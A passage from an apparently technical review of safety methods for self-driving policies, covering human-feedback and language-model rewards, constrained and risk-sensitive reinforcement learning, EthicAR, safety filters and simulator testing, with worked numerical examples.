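A language model can also turn people's reactions into feedback for the training algorithm. Sun, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Optimizing Autonomous Driving for Safety* that people can't practically give preferences frame by frame, and propose inferring them from bodily signals. If a driver's heart rate jumped during a rapid lane change, the language model would record a negative preference for that manoeuvre, while smooth, confident handling would count as a positive one. These preferences would then be used to fine-tune a policy that can already drive, with a penalty for straying from its starting behaviour.

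The paper describes a simulator room built with a steering wheel, pedals, a virtual-reality headset, a wristband that measures heart rate and sweating, an eye tracker and a camera. It also connects GPT-4o to the CARLA simulator and includes a few of the model's outputs. In one, GPT-4o imitates a human driver; in another, it tells a car how to reverse away from a building; and in a third, it advises a person on using the simulator. Converting heart rate into preferences, fine-tuning, and testing with data from New York and New Jersey were only planned. The paper reports no trained policy, driving results or baseline comparison.

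One published output shows why the interpreter needs checking. GPT-4o judged that it was safe to overtake because the car in front was driving steadily, but a car can drive steadily whether or not there is oncoming traffic. The model did add that a driver should make sure before proceeding.

Heart rate is also ambiguous. It may rise because the policy did something frightening, because another driver did, or because the headset is making the person ill. Sun and colleagues could ask participants after each drive which moments they disliked, then count how often the language model picked the same ones. Their design has an advantage over using takeovers as feedback, because it includes people playing pedestrians. If those people wore the sensors, the policy could learn from the fear of someone outside the car.

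### Writing reward code for people to choose between

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, leave the judging to people and use GPT-4 to write the rewards. They treat the rewards as a population that evolves:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains one policy on each.
3. People watch pairs of 30- to 40-second clips, choose the better driving, and tick boxes for what was good or needs improvement.
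4. The comparisons give each reward a score, and the program keeps new rewards that score at least as well as the average of their group.
5. GPT-4 changes one part of a successful reward or combines parts of two, using the ticked comments, and the cycle repeats.

The driving experiment ran for seven generations in the AirSim simulator. In each generation, ten evaluators each judged 20 pairs of clips, for 1,400 comparisons in all. Watching all the clips would have taken only about 30 hours, even if evaluators viewed the two clips in each pair one after the other. Training took far longer, about 50 hours per generation on 16 high-end processors.

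Scores came from the Elo system used in chess. Everyone starts at 1,500, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. After each comparison, the winner gains 32 times the probability, under the formula, that it would lose, and the loser drops by the same number of points.

A new group of evaluators then compared the best policy from each method. Eureka, an earlier system, improves only the best reward in each round and discards the others. The "automatic" versions replace human feedback with a programmed score and training statistics.

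| Driver | Elo score |
|---|---|
| Human | 1,586 |
| REvolve | 1,575 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1,529 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1,499 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1,411 |
| Expert-written reward | 1,397 |

According to the formula, evaluators would prefer REvolve to the expert-written reward about 74 per cent of the time, and to its automatic version about 57 per cent of the time. The first difference is convincing, but the second is small. One comparison between equally rated drivers moves their scores 32 points apart, so two results could account for the 46-point advantage of human feedback, and one could account for the 11-point gap between REvolve and the human driver. Hazra and colleagues also ran the search with only two random seeds, because of the cost.

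Hazra and colleagues also used the best reward to train new policies in a harder environment with more moving cars. The human driver completed all 1,000 steps, while the REvolve policy lasted 135 on average before a collision or another failure ended the drive. The programmed score hardly reflected this gap, at 0.75 for the human and 0.68 for the policy. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the policy's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, which a better reward would not fix.

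REvolve's main advantage for safety is that its rewards are readable code. A developer can use the code to calculate what chance of a crash a reward permits, which is difficult with a neural reward model. But GPT-4, which writes the rewards, can use only the variables on a fixed list, which includes speed, steering, collisions and the distance to whatever is in front. The list has no measure of the gap beside the car, so GPT-4 couldn't write a term for close passes even if evaluators complained about them in every generation. Its instructions also specify a speed of 9 to 10.5 metres per second (20 to 23 miles per hour), which would be too fast for staying behind most cyclists.

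### Distance, motion, wording and delay

A single image contains little information about motion. A cyclist riding straight can look identical to one about to swerve, and a van approaching at 20 miles per hour can look identical to one approaching at 50. Qu and colleagues supply the ego vehicle's speed as a number, but that doesn't indicate how fast other road users are moving.

Distance is also hard to judge from a small image. VLM-RL shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels, which its largest version of CLIP divides into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. If the camera has a 90-degree view, one metre of road width at a distance of ten metres covers about 11 pixels, so the difference between a 0.5-metre gap and a 1.5-metre gap is narrower than one patch. Developers should measure such gaps with the car's sensors, or read them from the simulator, and use the vision-language model for features that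 are hard to program, such as children waiting near a bus.

The wording of the descriptions determines which faults affect the score. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the car left the road but the score barely changed, because both descriptions were about collisions. If rewording the collision description raised an image's similarity to it by only 0.02, S would fall by 0.01, and the target speed could drop by a third of the maximum.

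The cut-offs of −0.03 and 0 may also suit only one version of CLIP. During a side collision, the largest version's score fell to −0.14, while the smallest version's stayed near −0.02. A constant score of −0.02 always sets the target speed to a third of the maximum, which may be why the policy trained with the smallest version drove slowly. The policy trained with a version of intermediate size averaged only about 2 km/h. Developers can test for such problems with little effort by scoring the same images with several wordings and model sizes, and counting how often the ranking of two images changes.

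Delay matters most if the car has to wait for the model's answer. *VLM-CASE* (2026) describes delay as a practical concern for systems that put a large network inside the control loop. VLM-RL avoids this problem by scoring stored images in batches during training, so the finished policy can drive without CLIP.

### Comparing the model's judgements with people's

None of the driving results above measures whether a model and a person would judge the same manoeuvre alike. Huang and colleagues plot CLIP's scores for selected scenes and show them falling as a car runs into the one ahead, but do not compare the scores with human ratings. Their proof that maximising the score leads to desired driving assumes that CLIP captures the meaning of the images accurately, which a comparison with human ratings would test. REvolve's evaluators judged the finished policies, so their answers show whether GPT-4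 wrote useful rewards but do not test whether it can recognise good driving.

A developer could test a model's judgement directly on Waymo's public ratings, which provide up to 1,437 pairs of trajectories. The model would pick the better trajectory in each pair, and the developer would count how often it matches the raters. A second group of people should judge the same pairs for comparison, because a model that agrees with the raters 75 per cent of the time is doing well if other people agree 78 per cent of the time, but badly if they agree 95 per cent of the time.

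Simple agreement can mislead when most driving is safe. If people label 90 per cent of clips as safe, a model that always answers "safe" agrees with them 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If 90% of the clips are labelled safe, a model that always answers "safe" has an observed agreement of 0.9 with the labels. The agreement expected by chance is also 0.9, so κ is zero. The developer should also report how many dangerous clips the model missed.

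High agreement could still hide a moral bias. In 2024 Kazuhiro Takemoto tested four language models, including GPT-4, on Moral Machine dilemmas. The models' choices broadly matched people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to be more one-sided. Suppose people split 70–30 on a dilemma and a model, asked repeatedly, splits 95–5. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the model's answers would score the two options 2.9 apart, compared with 0.85 for people's answers, so this preference would more easily outweigh other parts of the reward.

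Changing one detail at a time can reveal such biases in everyday driving. The developer could show the model the same pass at the same gap and speed, but replace the cyclist with a pedestrian, a child or someone in a wheelchair. A lower safety score for the child may be reasonable, since children move less predictably. If the score changes when only the person's skin colour or clothing is different, the developer shouldn't train on those scores without a much better explanation.

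## Limiting risk with constraints and risk measures

Whether developers write a reward by hand or learn it from people's judgements, it combines safety and progress into one number, so enough progress can make up for a dangerous pass. Developers can instead measure danger separately, as a cost, and train the policy to keep that cost below a limit. They then have to choose whether the limit applies to the average trip or to the worst ones, and what the car should do if the policy picks a dangerous action anyway.

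### Penalties and limits

Penalizing risk in the reward can work quite well. In *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning*, Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to cross junctions with a blocked view, using a reward that penalized risky situations as well as collisions. The policy chose safer actions than one penalized only for collisions, and was less over-cautious than a set of hand-written rules. But every penalty needs a weight, which determines how much danger the policy will accept in exchange for other rewards.

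Suppose passing a cyclist immediately earns four more points than waiting but adds 0.02 to the expected cost. With a penalty weight of 300, the added cost subtracts six points, so the policy waits. If the developer later doubles the points for speed, passing earns eight more points than waiting and the penalty is still six, so the policy passes, even though nobody's view of the danger has changed.

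A limit doesn't shift when the reward does. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each state and action, and a limit η, to the usual learning problem. The aim is to

maximise J(π) while keeping D(π) ≤ η

where J is the policy's expected discounted reward and D is its expected discounted cost. If waiting costs nothing and η is 0.01, the policy can pass at once in no more than half of these encounters, however many points speed earns. It also gains nothing by passing less often than that, so it will use up the whole allowance whenever danger earns reward.

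The usual way to solve the problem is to combine the two goals in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

J(π) − λ × (D(π) − η)

The multiplier λ is a penalty weight that training adjusts automatically. The policy changes to raise the expression, while λ changes to lower it:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (D(π) − η))

Suppose the limit is 0.6, the measured cost is 1.0, λ is 2 and the step size is 0.5. The new λ is 2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.2, so the policy now gives up to 2.2 points of reward to avoid one unit of cost. If its cost then falls to 0.5, λ drops to 2.15. In the cyclist example, λ would settle at 200, where the penalty equals the four points gained by passing. Doubling the points for speed would raise λ to 400 and leave the share of immediate passes unchanged.

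The policy can break the limit many times during training because λ rises only after the cost exceeds the limit. These violations are harmless in a simulator but not on a street. At convergence, the average cost meets the limit if training finds the best policy for each λ and measures its cost accurately. Neural networks do both only approximately, and λ can swing back and forth without settling. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that learning gets harder near the limit because a fairly safe policy rarely produces a cost to learn from.

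Even a policy that meets the limit exactly in training meets it only on average, for the simulator's mix of traffic and the developer's definition of cost. It may still exceed the limit on a particular trip, or in a city with twice as many cyclists.

### Averages that hide disasters

Suppose policy A has a cost of 1 in every run, while policy B has a cost of 0 in 98 runs out of 100 and 40 in the other two. B's mean cost is 0.8, so a limit of 0.9 on mean cost allows B and rules out A. If a cost of 1 represents a hard stop and 40 represents a broken leg, most people would want the limit to allow A and rule out B.

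Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 5 per cent, B's worst cases are two runs with a cost of 40 and three with a cost of zero, so its CVaR is 80/5 = 16. A's CVaR is 1, so a limit on CVaR would favour A.

The general formula, for a return X where higher is better, is

CVaR = the highest value, over all x, of x − (1/α) × the average of max(x − X, 0)

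If B's costs are written as returns of 0 and −40, the best choice of x is 0. The average shortfall below 0 is 0.8, and dividing it by 0.05 gives the same 16, but with a minus sign because these are returns. Yu and colleagues use a simpler definition, which averages the outcomes strictly below the cut-off for the worst 5 per cent. The two definitions agree for smooth distributions, but the simpler definition would give −40 for B because it leaves out the three harmless runs.

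Value at risk (VaR), an older measure from finance, is the cut-off itself. For B at 5 per cent it is 0, the same as for a policy that never hurts anyone, because VaR doesn't measure how bad outcomes get beyond the cut-off. It can still be a better basis for choosing actions than the mean. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019), a CARLA policy that chose actions by a quantile of this kind did better than one that used the mean on every safety measure except collisions with cars, though the impact of those collisions was half as great.

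Lowering α focuses CVaR on the worst outcomes but leaves fewer runs to estimate it from. At 100 per cent, CVaR is the mean of all runs, while at 1 per cent it uses only the worst ten in every thousand. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) describes a method that trains a policy to maximise CVaR and lets the operator adjust its caution after deployment.

CVaR also reflects any faults in the reward it is computed from. A low return can mean that the car hit somebody or that it sat at a junction for a minute, and maximising CVaR discourages both. If the reward counts only harm to passengers, the worst 5 per cent of cases will be those that are worst for passengers.

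### Predicting the range of outcomes

An ordinary value network predicts one number for each action, the average return, so it can't separate A from B except by their means. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole distribution of returns, Z. The return from an action has the same distribution as

r + γZ(s′, a′)

which is the usual equation for values with a random quantity in place of the average.

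Many versions represent the distribution by its quantiles. To learn the 5 per cent quantile, training multiplies the error by 0.95 when the outcome is below the prediction and by 0.05 when it is above. The prediction settles where about 5 per cent of outcomes fall below it, because the larger weight on those outcomes then balances the smaller weight on the other 95 per cent. If the network predicts 20 evenly spaced quantiles, the average of the lowest five estimates the CVaR for the worst quarter of cases.

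The policy can then pick the action with the highest CVaR. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) applies this to merging and crossing at junctions with a blocked view. In one example, an approaching vehicle drives cooperatively, which raises the CVaR of accelerating, so the self-driving car accelerates. A single network was trained on more than 1,000 scenarios, with α drawn at random between 0 and 1 so that it could learn many levels of caution.

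### Unpredictable traffic and unfamiliar situations

Two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. For example, a cyclist may or may not swerve round a pothole, and no amount of training data will let the car predict which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. A policy trained without examples of cargo bikes may be confident but wrong about how one will move, and more examples would help.

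The predicted distribution of returns captures only aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, researchers often train several networks on different samples of the same experience. The networks' predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones.

In 2021 Carl-Johan Hoel, Krister Wolff and Leo Laine combined the two methods at junctions with blocked views. Their policy could use the spread of predicted outcomes to trade off crossing time against risk. It could also use the disagreement between networks to detect situations unlike those in its training and avoid acting on unfounded estimates.

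Yu and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty as the average spread within each network's predictions, and epistemic uncertainty as the spread between the networks' CVaR estimates. They also give each network a random component that training can't change, which keeps the networks' outputs from matching by chance in unfamiliar situations. They tested the car at a four-lane junction with no traffic lights and ten other vehicles, with 200 trials each of turning left, turning right and going straight.

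A standard distributional policy collided in 14.7 per cent of the 600 trials. The policy trained for CVaR with several networks collided in 10.5 per cent. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from CVaR and how much from using several networks. Both rates are far too high for public roads, and the simulation had no pedestrians or cyclists.

### How EthicAR turns harm into a cost

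Li and Okhrin's EthicAR is the most explicit attempt so far to combine a cost limit with ethical principles. Its ethical content comes from formulas by Geisslinger and colleagues, and it uses no human feedback, such as comparisons, ratings or corrections of its driving.

EthicAR's policy observes the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists and has a memory of recent time steps. It chooses a sideways position, a speed and a planning time of up to two seconds. A conventional planner turns these into a smooth path, which conventional controllers follow.

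To compute the cost, the program predicts where other road users will be along the planned path. For vehicles it uses a trained network that gives an expected position and an uncertainty. For pedestrians and cyclists it uses the path they actually took in the recording, with random noise added. It then estimates the probability of collision at each moment in two stages:

1. It places an outline of the ego vehicle and of the other road user at their expected positions. If the outlines don't overlap, the probability is 0.
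2. If they do overlap, the probability is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the two positions measured in standard deviations of the prediction.

Risk is this probability multiplied by harm, which depends on the change in speed that each party suffers:

Δv of A = (mass of B / combined mass) × relative speed

For example, if a 1,500 kg car hits a 90 kg cyclist and bicycle at a relative speed of 5 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by 0.3. Harm then follows the same S-shaped curve as in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner.

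In "ethical" mode, the cost is the sum of the average, equality and worst-off terms, each multiplied by 3.33. In "selfish" mode, it includes only the risk to the ego vehicle. The limit applies to the discounted total cost over a drive, so a limit of 0.6 is not a probability. In ethical mode, if the three terms add up to 0.18 in the first step of a drive, that step alone uses up the limit.

Most steps have a cost close to zero, so the policy rarely sees the events it most needs to learn from. Li and Okhrin use prioritised experience replay, which stores past steps and revisits the surprising ones more often. A step's priority is

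weight × error in predicted reward + weight × error in predicted cost

and the weights shift towards whichever error is larger. If one step in 1,000 has 50 times the priority of the rest, and the program samples in proportion to priority, training revisits it 4.8 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent. A correction reduces the bias that this introduces.

### What EthicAR achieved

Li and Okhrin trained each policy in MetaDrive for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings, then tested it on 75 others. All the policies used the same basic reward, which included small terminal penalties for collisions. The table gives the results at a cost limit of 0.6, with the reported spread.

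| Training | Risk to others | Risk to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| No cost | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |
| Ethical cost as a penalty in the reward | 0.158 ± 0.135 | 0.045 ± 0.015 |
| Ethical limit, without prioritised replay | 0.165 ± 0.135 | 0.049 ± 0.020 |
| Ethical limit with replay, without memory | 0.213 ± 0.193 | 0.046 ± 0.023 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |

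The limit alone did no better than a penalty. Risk to others was 0.165 with the limit and 0.158 with the penalty, and fell to 0.071 only when Li and Okhrin added prioritised replay to the limit. They did not test the penalty with prioritised replay, so it is unclear whether the limit was needed. A limit still has the advantage that it stays the same when the reward changes, but only if training can enforce it. In the training runs that Li and Okhrin plot, which use a looser limit of 1.0, EthicAR was the only policy to settle within the limit.

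Retraining seems to move the results by more than the 0.028 gap between the ethical and selfish modes. The selfish policy's risk to others was 0.099 at a limit of 0.6, 0.157 at 0.75 and 0.119 at 1.0, and its risk to itself, the only risk it was trained to limit, was lowest at the loosest setting. The spreads are also large. If they are standard deviations across the 75 scenarios, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors, which would be fairly good evidence on its own. The drop from 0.398 to 0.071 is much too large to be due to retraining.

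In one test scenario, the car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The policy trained without a cost tried to overtake with an uncomfortably small gap, and so did the versions without prioritised replay or memory. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist, and the risk to others stayed at or below 0.1. A careful instructor would want this behaviour, though this is one of four scenarios that Li and Okhrin chose to illustrate.

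They also found that EthicAR faced less risk itself in ethical mode than in selfish mode, and they suggest that considerate driving makes everyone safer. That is plausible, since avoiding a collision protects both parties. At the limit of 1.0, however, the ethical policy's own risk was higher than the selfish policy's (0.031 versus 0.025).

### Problems with EthicAR's risk formula

Li and Okhrin trained the policies to reduce a risk formula and tested them with the same formula. A lower score shows that training worked, but the test can't detect dangers the formula leaves out. They also measured time to collision and found that EthicAR rarely combined a time below two seconds with a high risk. They don't report how many of the 75 test drives ended in a collision, which would be the obvious independent check.

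The distance-based term gives the chance that the other road user will end up further from its expected position than the car is, which differs from the chance that the two will collide. The table compares these probabilities for a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide and a bicycle 1.8 metres long and 0.6 metres wide, pointing the same way, with the same uncertainty in both directions.

| Expected position of the cyclist | Standard deviation | EthicAR's formula | Chance of contact at that moment |
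|---|---|---|---|
| At the centre of the car | 5 m | 1 | 9% |
| 2 m ahead of the car's centre, still within its outline | 0.5 m | 0.0003 | 97% |
| Beside the car, with a gap of 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0 | 16% |

In the middle row, a collision is almost certain, yet the formula gives a value close to zero because the cyclist is four standard deviations from the car's centre. The program uses the highest risk along the planned path, so it would still detect the danger if the path continued straight through the cyclist. Using the highest risk doesn't help in the last row, because any pass in which the expected outlines don't overlap has a risk of zero, whether the gap is ten centimetres or two metres. The worst-off term might still reflect a close pass, but Li and Okhrin don't specify whether the program counts harm when the outlines don't overlap.

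The harm figures raise doubts too. Li and Okhrin list one set of constants, whereas Geisslinger and colleagues used separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles. If EthicAR applies the same curve to everybody, it probably understates how badly a cyclist would be hurt relative to a driver. The unit of speed is also unclear. Li and Okhrin report a risk of 0.7 at one junction. If speeds are in metres per second, that would require a change in speed of at least 64 miles per hour. They may have used kilometres per hour, or combined several risks in one figure. Either way, 0.071 is useful only for comparison with the other policies and doesn't mean a 7 per cent chance of injury.

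To fix these faults, a developer could integrate over the predicted positions to calculate the probability that the two outlines overlap, then test the policy with a different measure, such as the gap it leaves when passing cyclists. The developer would also have to stop using the recorded future movements of pedestrians and cyclists, since a real car doesn't have them. Li and Okhrin list predicting these road users' movements as future work.

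### Learning the cost from labels

People may find it easier to recognise unsafe driving than to write a formula for it. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) keep a written reward and learn the cost from labels. An evaluator watches a stretch of driving and marks it unsafe if anything unsafe happens. A network learns from these labels to assign a cost of 0 or 1 to each state-action pair. The policy then trains to keep the total cost below a limit, and the cycle repeats.

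The difficulty is working out which moment was unsafe. If each moment has its own probability of being safe, the probability that the whole stretch is safe is their product. Over 500 steps that are each 99 per cent safe, the product is 0.7 per cent, and with slightly worse steps it is practically zero, which makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore copy the label of the stretch to every moment in it and train an ordinary classifier. The best estimate for a moment then becomes

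probability of being safe = appearances in safe stretches / all appearances

and the cost is 1 if this is below one half.

Suppose waiting at a red light appears in 30 safe stretches and 50 unsafe ones, because the policy often does something reckless afterwards. The estimated probability that waiting is safe is 30/80, or 37.5 per cent, so the network wrongly marks it as unsafe. If the labels are perfect, the network can't mark an unsafe moment as safe, because an unsafe moment never appears in a safe stretch. Chirra and colleagues prove that, in this case, a policy that meets the limit on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost, as long as the labels cover every state and action.

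Real labels contain errors. If an evaluator labels every moment but misses more than half of the close passes, the network learns that close passes are safe. Over-caution can also reinforce itself. If the network marks every attempt to pass a cyclist as unsafe, the policy stops passing, and the evaluator never sees a good pass that would correct the mistake.

The evaluator saves time by labelling only trajectories with enough states unlike those already labelled. In a simple task where a small robot had to stay between two boundaries, training with about 890 labels, one for each run of 500 steps, reduced violations to 1.9 per cent of steps. The best result with the true cost was 0.4 per cent. In this task and one other, Chirra and colleagues reused the learned cost to train a robot with a different body. If that works for cars, a company could keep using its labels when it changes vehicles.

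The driving test used a basic simulator with three situations: a blocked road, a lane change, and overtaking on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. The true cost covered leaving the road, reversing, speeding and coming too close to other vehicles. The policy did these things about as rarely as one trained on the true cost, and far less often than one trained on the reward alone. Chirra and colleagues show these results as curves but don't give numbers for the final rates.

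A script, not a person, generated the labels from the true cost. In the driving tests it labelled every moment, because an untrained policy drove so badly that any longer stretch would have been unsafe. The blocked-road task needed about 6,200 trajectories of 100 steps, or 620,000 labels. At two seconds each, a person would need almost 350 hours to label them. Starting from a policy that can already drive would make longer stretches usable and better test the method's main advantage.

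Even with good labels, evaluators decide only what counts as unsafe, and the developer sets the limit on unsafe behavior. The scoring is also only 0 or 1, so driving slightly too fast counts the same as nearly hitting a child.

### Guarding against the worst at every step

A comparison or a label doesn't say how much weight the worst outcomes should get. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*, study a learner that gets its reward from people's comparisons but chooses its actions by a strict risk measure. Ordinary CVaR averages over the worst trips. Iterated CVaR applies the same idea at every step:

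value of an action = reward now + CVaR of the value of the next state

Suppose a car makes 20 decisions on a trip, and each has a 5 per cent chance of forcing somebody else to brake hard. The average trip has one such event, and the worst 5 per cent of trips average about 3.4. Iterated CVaR at 5 per cent gives 20, as if every decision forced someone to brake hard. This measure protects against danger at each moment, but a car that followed it strictly might be too cautious ever to pull out of a side street.

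Chen and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the total amount by which the learner falls short of the best policy, by this risk measure, over K trips of H steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than

√(K × H³ × α^−(H+1)) × (√(H × D_P) + √(D_R/m))

D_P and D_R measure how complicated the traffic and the reward are. The constant m is the minimum sensitivity of people's answers to differences in reward, so noisier answers slow learning. Regret grows with the square root of K, the number of trips, so the average shortfall per trip approaches zero as K increases. Chen and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for risk-sensitive learning from human comparisons.

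The guarantee has little practical use for driving because the number of trips needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to α^−(H+1). With α at 5 per cent and only ten steps, this factor is 20¹¹, or about 200 trillion. A related result for a simpler setting without human feedback shows that this kind of exponential growth is unavoidable in general.

The proof also assumes that people compare trajectories by their total reward. Somebody who rejects a trajectory because of one frightening second may not be adding up rewards. The learner infers only the reward from the comparisons, while the developer chooses α, which determines how cautious the car is.

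### Filters that override the policy

A cost limit or a risk measure changes what the policy tends to do, but the trained policy can still choose a dangerous action. A safety filter checks each action before the car carries it out and replaces it if necessary.

Responsibility-sensitive safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, defines a minimum safe gap for each situation. Behind another vehicle the gap is

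v_r × ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_own) − v_f² / (2b_front)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the following and leading vehicles, and ρ is the follower's response time. The formula covers the worst case within set bounds, in which the follower accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at only b_own, while the leader brakes as hard as b_front. If the gap gets too small, the follower must brake.

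If two cars are travelling at 14 metres per second (31 miles per hour), with ρ at 0.5 seconds, a at 2 metres per second squared, b_own at 4 and b_front at 8, the minimum gap is 23 metres. If the following car can reliably brake at 6, the gap drops to 14 metres. The proof that a car obeying the rules won't cause a collision holds only if these values are right, the sensors are accurate, and other drivers stay within the assumed bounds. On ice, b_own would have to be much lower.

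The model is about blame, though it also requires a car to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing if it can do so without causing another. It has no term for how badly anyone would be hurt.

Control barrier functions take a more general approach. The designer writes a function h that is positive when the car is safe and limits how quickly it may fall. Yu and colleagues use the squared distance between two points minus the square of the required separation:

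h = distance² − separation²

and require that h at the next step is at least (1 − k) times h now, with k between 0 and 1. Suppose the separation is 4 metres and k is 0.1. At a distance of 10 metres, h is 84 and may fall to 75.6, so the car may come 43 centimetres closer in one step. At 5 metres, it may come only 9 centimetres closer. The car can approach quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets near. The filter picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies this condition for every nearby vehicle and road edge.

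Steering and braking affect distance only through speed and direction, so Yu and colleagues' full condition also includes the second derivative of h. They tighten this condition when uncertainty is high. They also allow the car to follow the policy's action instead of the filter's. When the current uncertainty is higher than in 80 per cent of recorded steps, the car does this only if more than 80 per cent of the networks give the policy's action a better CVaR than the filter's. In familiar situations a smaller share is enough.

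| System | Collisions | Trips over 20 seconds | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10.5% | 1.2% | 89.5% |
| Filter that the networks can overrule | 3.7% | 4.7% | 93.2% |
| Filter always in force | 2.8% | 27.8% | 73.3% |

The filter prevented most of the remaining collisions. Applying it all the time made the car hesitate for more than 20 seconds in over a quarter of trips, and the five fewer collisions in 600 trips could be due to chance. Letting the networks override the filter looks like the better compromise here, but it gives up the guarantee, because the car can still take an action that fails the safety condition.

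The guarantee was limited anyway, as shown by the 17 collisions that occurred with the filter always in force. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the car may not be able to brake or steer hard enough to satisfy the condition, and that the filter looks only one step ahead and ignores how other vehicles' states change. It therefore doesn't account for a cyclist who swerves.

A developer could use the same mathematics to enforce a passing distance, by adding 1.5 metres to the separation for cyclists. On a narrow road the car would then wait until it had room to pass. If an oncoming van appeared halfway through a pass, there might be no action that kept the required distance from both the van and the bicycle. The filter would need a separate rule for which distance to give up, because the equations don't determine that.

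## Testing the policy in simulators

In a simulator, a developer can stage the moment when an oncoming van and a bicycle both need room, repeat it a thousand times, and see which of them the car crowds. A sensible test has six steps:

1. Set aside scenes that play no part in training or in choosing between versions of the policy.
2. Let the policy drive these scenes in a closed loop, several times each, and do the same with the version it would replace.
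3. Report risk separately for the car's occupants, people in other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.
4. Show new raters pairs of drives without saying which policy produced which, and include some views from the cyclist's position.
5. Search deliberately for rare failures.
6. Apply a release rule that the developer wrote down before seeing any results.

Keeping test scenes separate from development is hard. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, for a driving challenge run by NVIDIA. They tested it on 433 scenes it had never trained on, but they also used those scenes to choose the training recipe, the rules around the policy and the version they submitted. A good score on them therefore partly reflects selection. The model's third place on the challenge's private leaderboard is cleaner evidence of its performance.

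Reporting risk separately for each group of road users matters because total risk can fall even when the risk to one group rises. If a new version doubles the risk to cyclists from 1 unit to 2 but cuts the risk to people in other vehicles from 10 to 6, total risk still falls by 27 per cent.

### What four simulators can show

| Simulator | What it simulates | Do other road users react? | Ethical claims it can support |
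|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Computer-generated towns, with camera images and vehicle physics | Yes, by simple programmed rules, or they follow a script | The policy leaves room or slows down in the situations the developer staged |
| MetaDrive | Simplified roads, generated by a program or copied from recordings | Generated vehicles do; recorded ones may only replay | One training method produces less measured risk than another over many roads |
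| NAVSIM, original version | A four-second plan in a recorded city scene | No | The plan avoids the people and vehicles in the recording |
| AlpaSim | Drives of 10 to 20 seconds through reconstructions of real streets | Not in the 2026 challenge | The policy keeps clear of others using camera images, and recovers from its own errors |

NVIDIA's AlpaSim is the newest of the four. At every step, it renders new camera images from the car's current position (*OpenLongTail*, 2026), so if the policy drifts towards the kerb, the kerb appears closer in the images. It uses a separate map and ground surface to determine whether the car has hit something or left the road. NVIDIA first released it with roughly 900 scenes of 20 seconds each, or only about five hours of driving.

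Errors in the rendered images could also change how a policy drives. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes testing for this by keeping the traffic, physics and starting positions fixed and swapping only the program that renders the images. If a policy hits more cyclists after the swap, the developer can attribute the increase to the images rather than to how the policy weighs cyclists' safety.

None of the four simulators can show how frightened a cyclist would be, or how often a given situation arises on real roads. A developer can measure the distance between the car and a bicycle in any of them, but has to add that measure because the standard scores mostly count collisions.

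### Why replayed traffic distorts a test of yielding

In replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the tested car does. This method is common because it takes few resources and looks realistic. *MixSim* (2023) describes it as the self-driving industry's usual way of testing in simulation, and the AlpaSim challenge used it too.

Suppose a recording shows a driver turning across a cyclist's path and the cyclist braking to avoid a crash. In the replay, the cyclist brakes at the same moment whatever the policy does, so a policy that cuts across doesn't cause a crash. The test favours this policy over a safer one that waits, because waiting reduces progress.

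If the recorded driver waited, the replayed cyclist rides straight through, and a policy that fails to wait will hit the bicycle. Replay can therefore test yielding only where the recorded driver yielded. Even there, it overestimates crashes because a real cyclist might brake, but that error is reasonable in a safety test.

Merging has the opposite problem. If the tested car pulls out 40 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 12 metres per second, a real driver would ease off slightly. The replayed vehicle doesn't slow down, so it reaches that point 3.3 seconds later and may hit the back of a car that did nothing unusual. Seo and Joa's AlpaSim test, like NAVSIM's rules, didn't count collisions from behind against the tested car. This avoids penalising reasonable merges, but dangerous merges that lead to the same kind of collision also go unpenalised.

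The scoring can make patience look worse still. On Gao and colleagues' test, a drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays far from its route. Otherwise it scores

min(progress / 0.8, 1)

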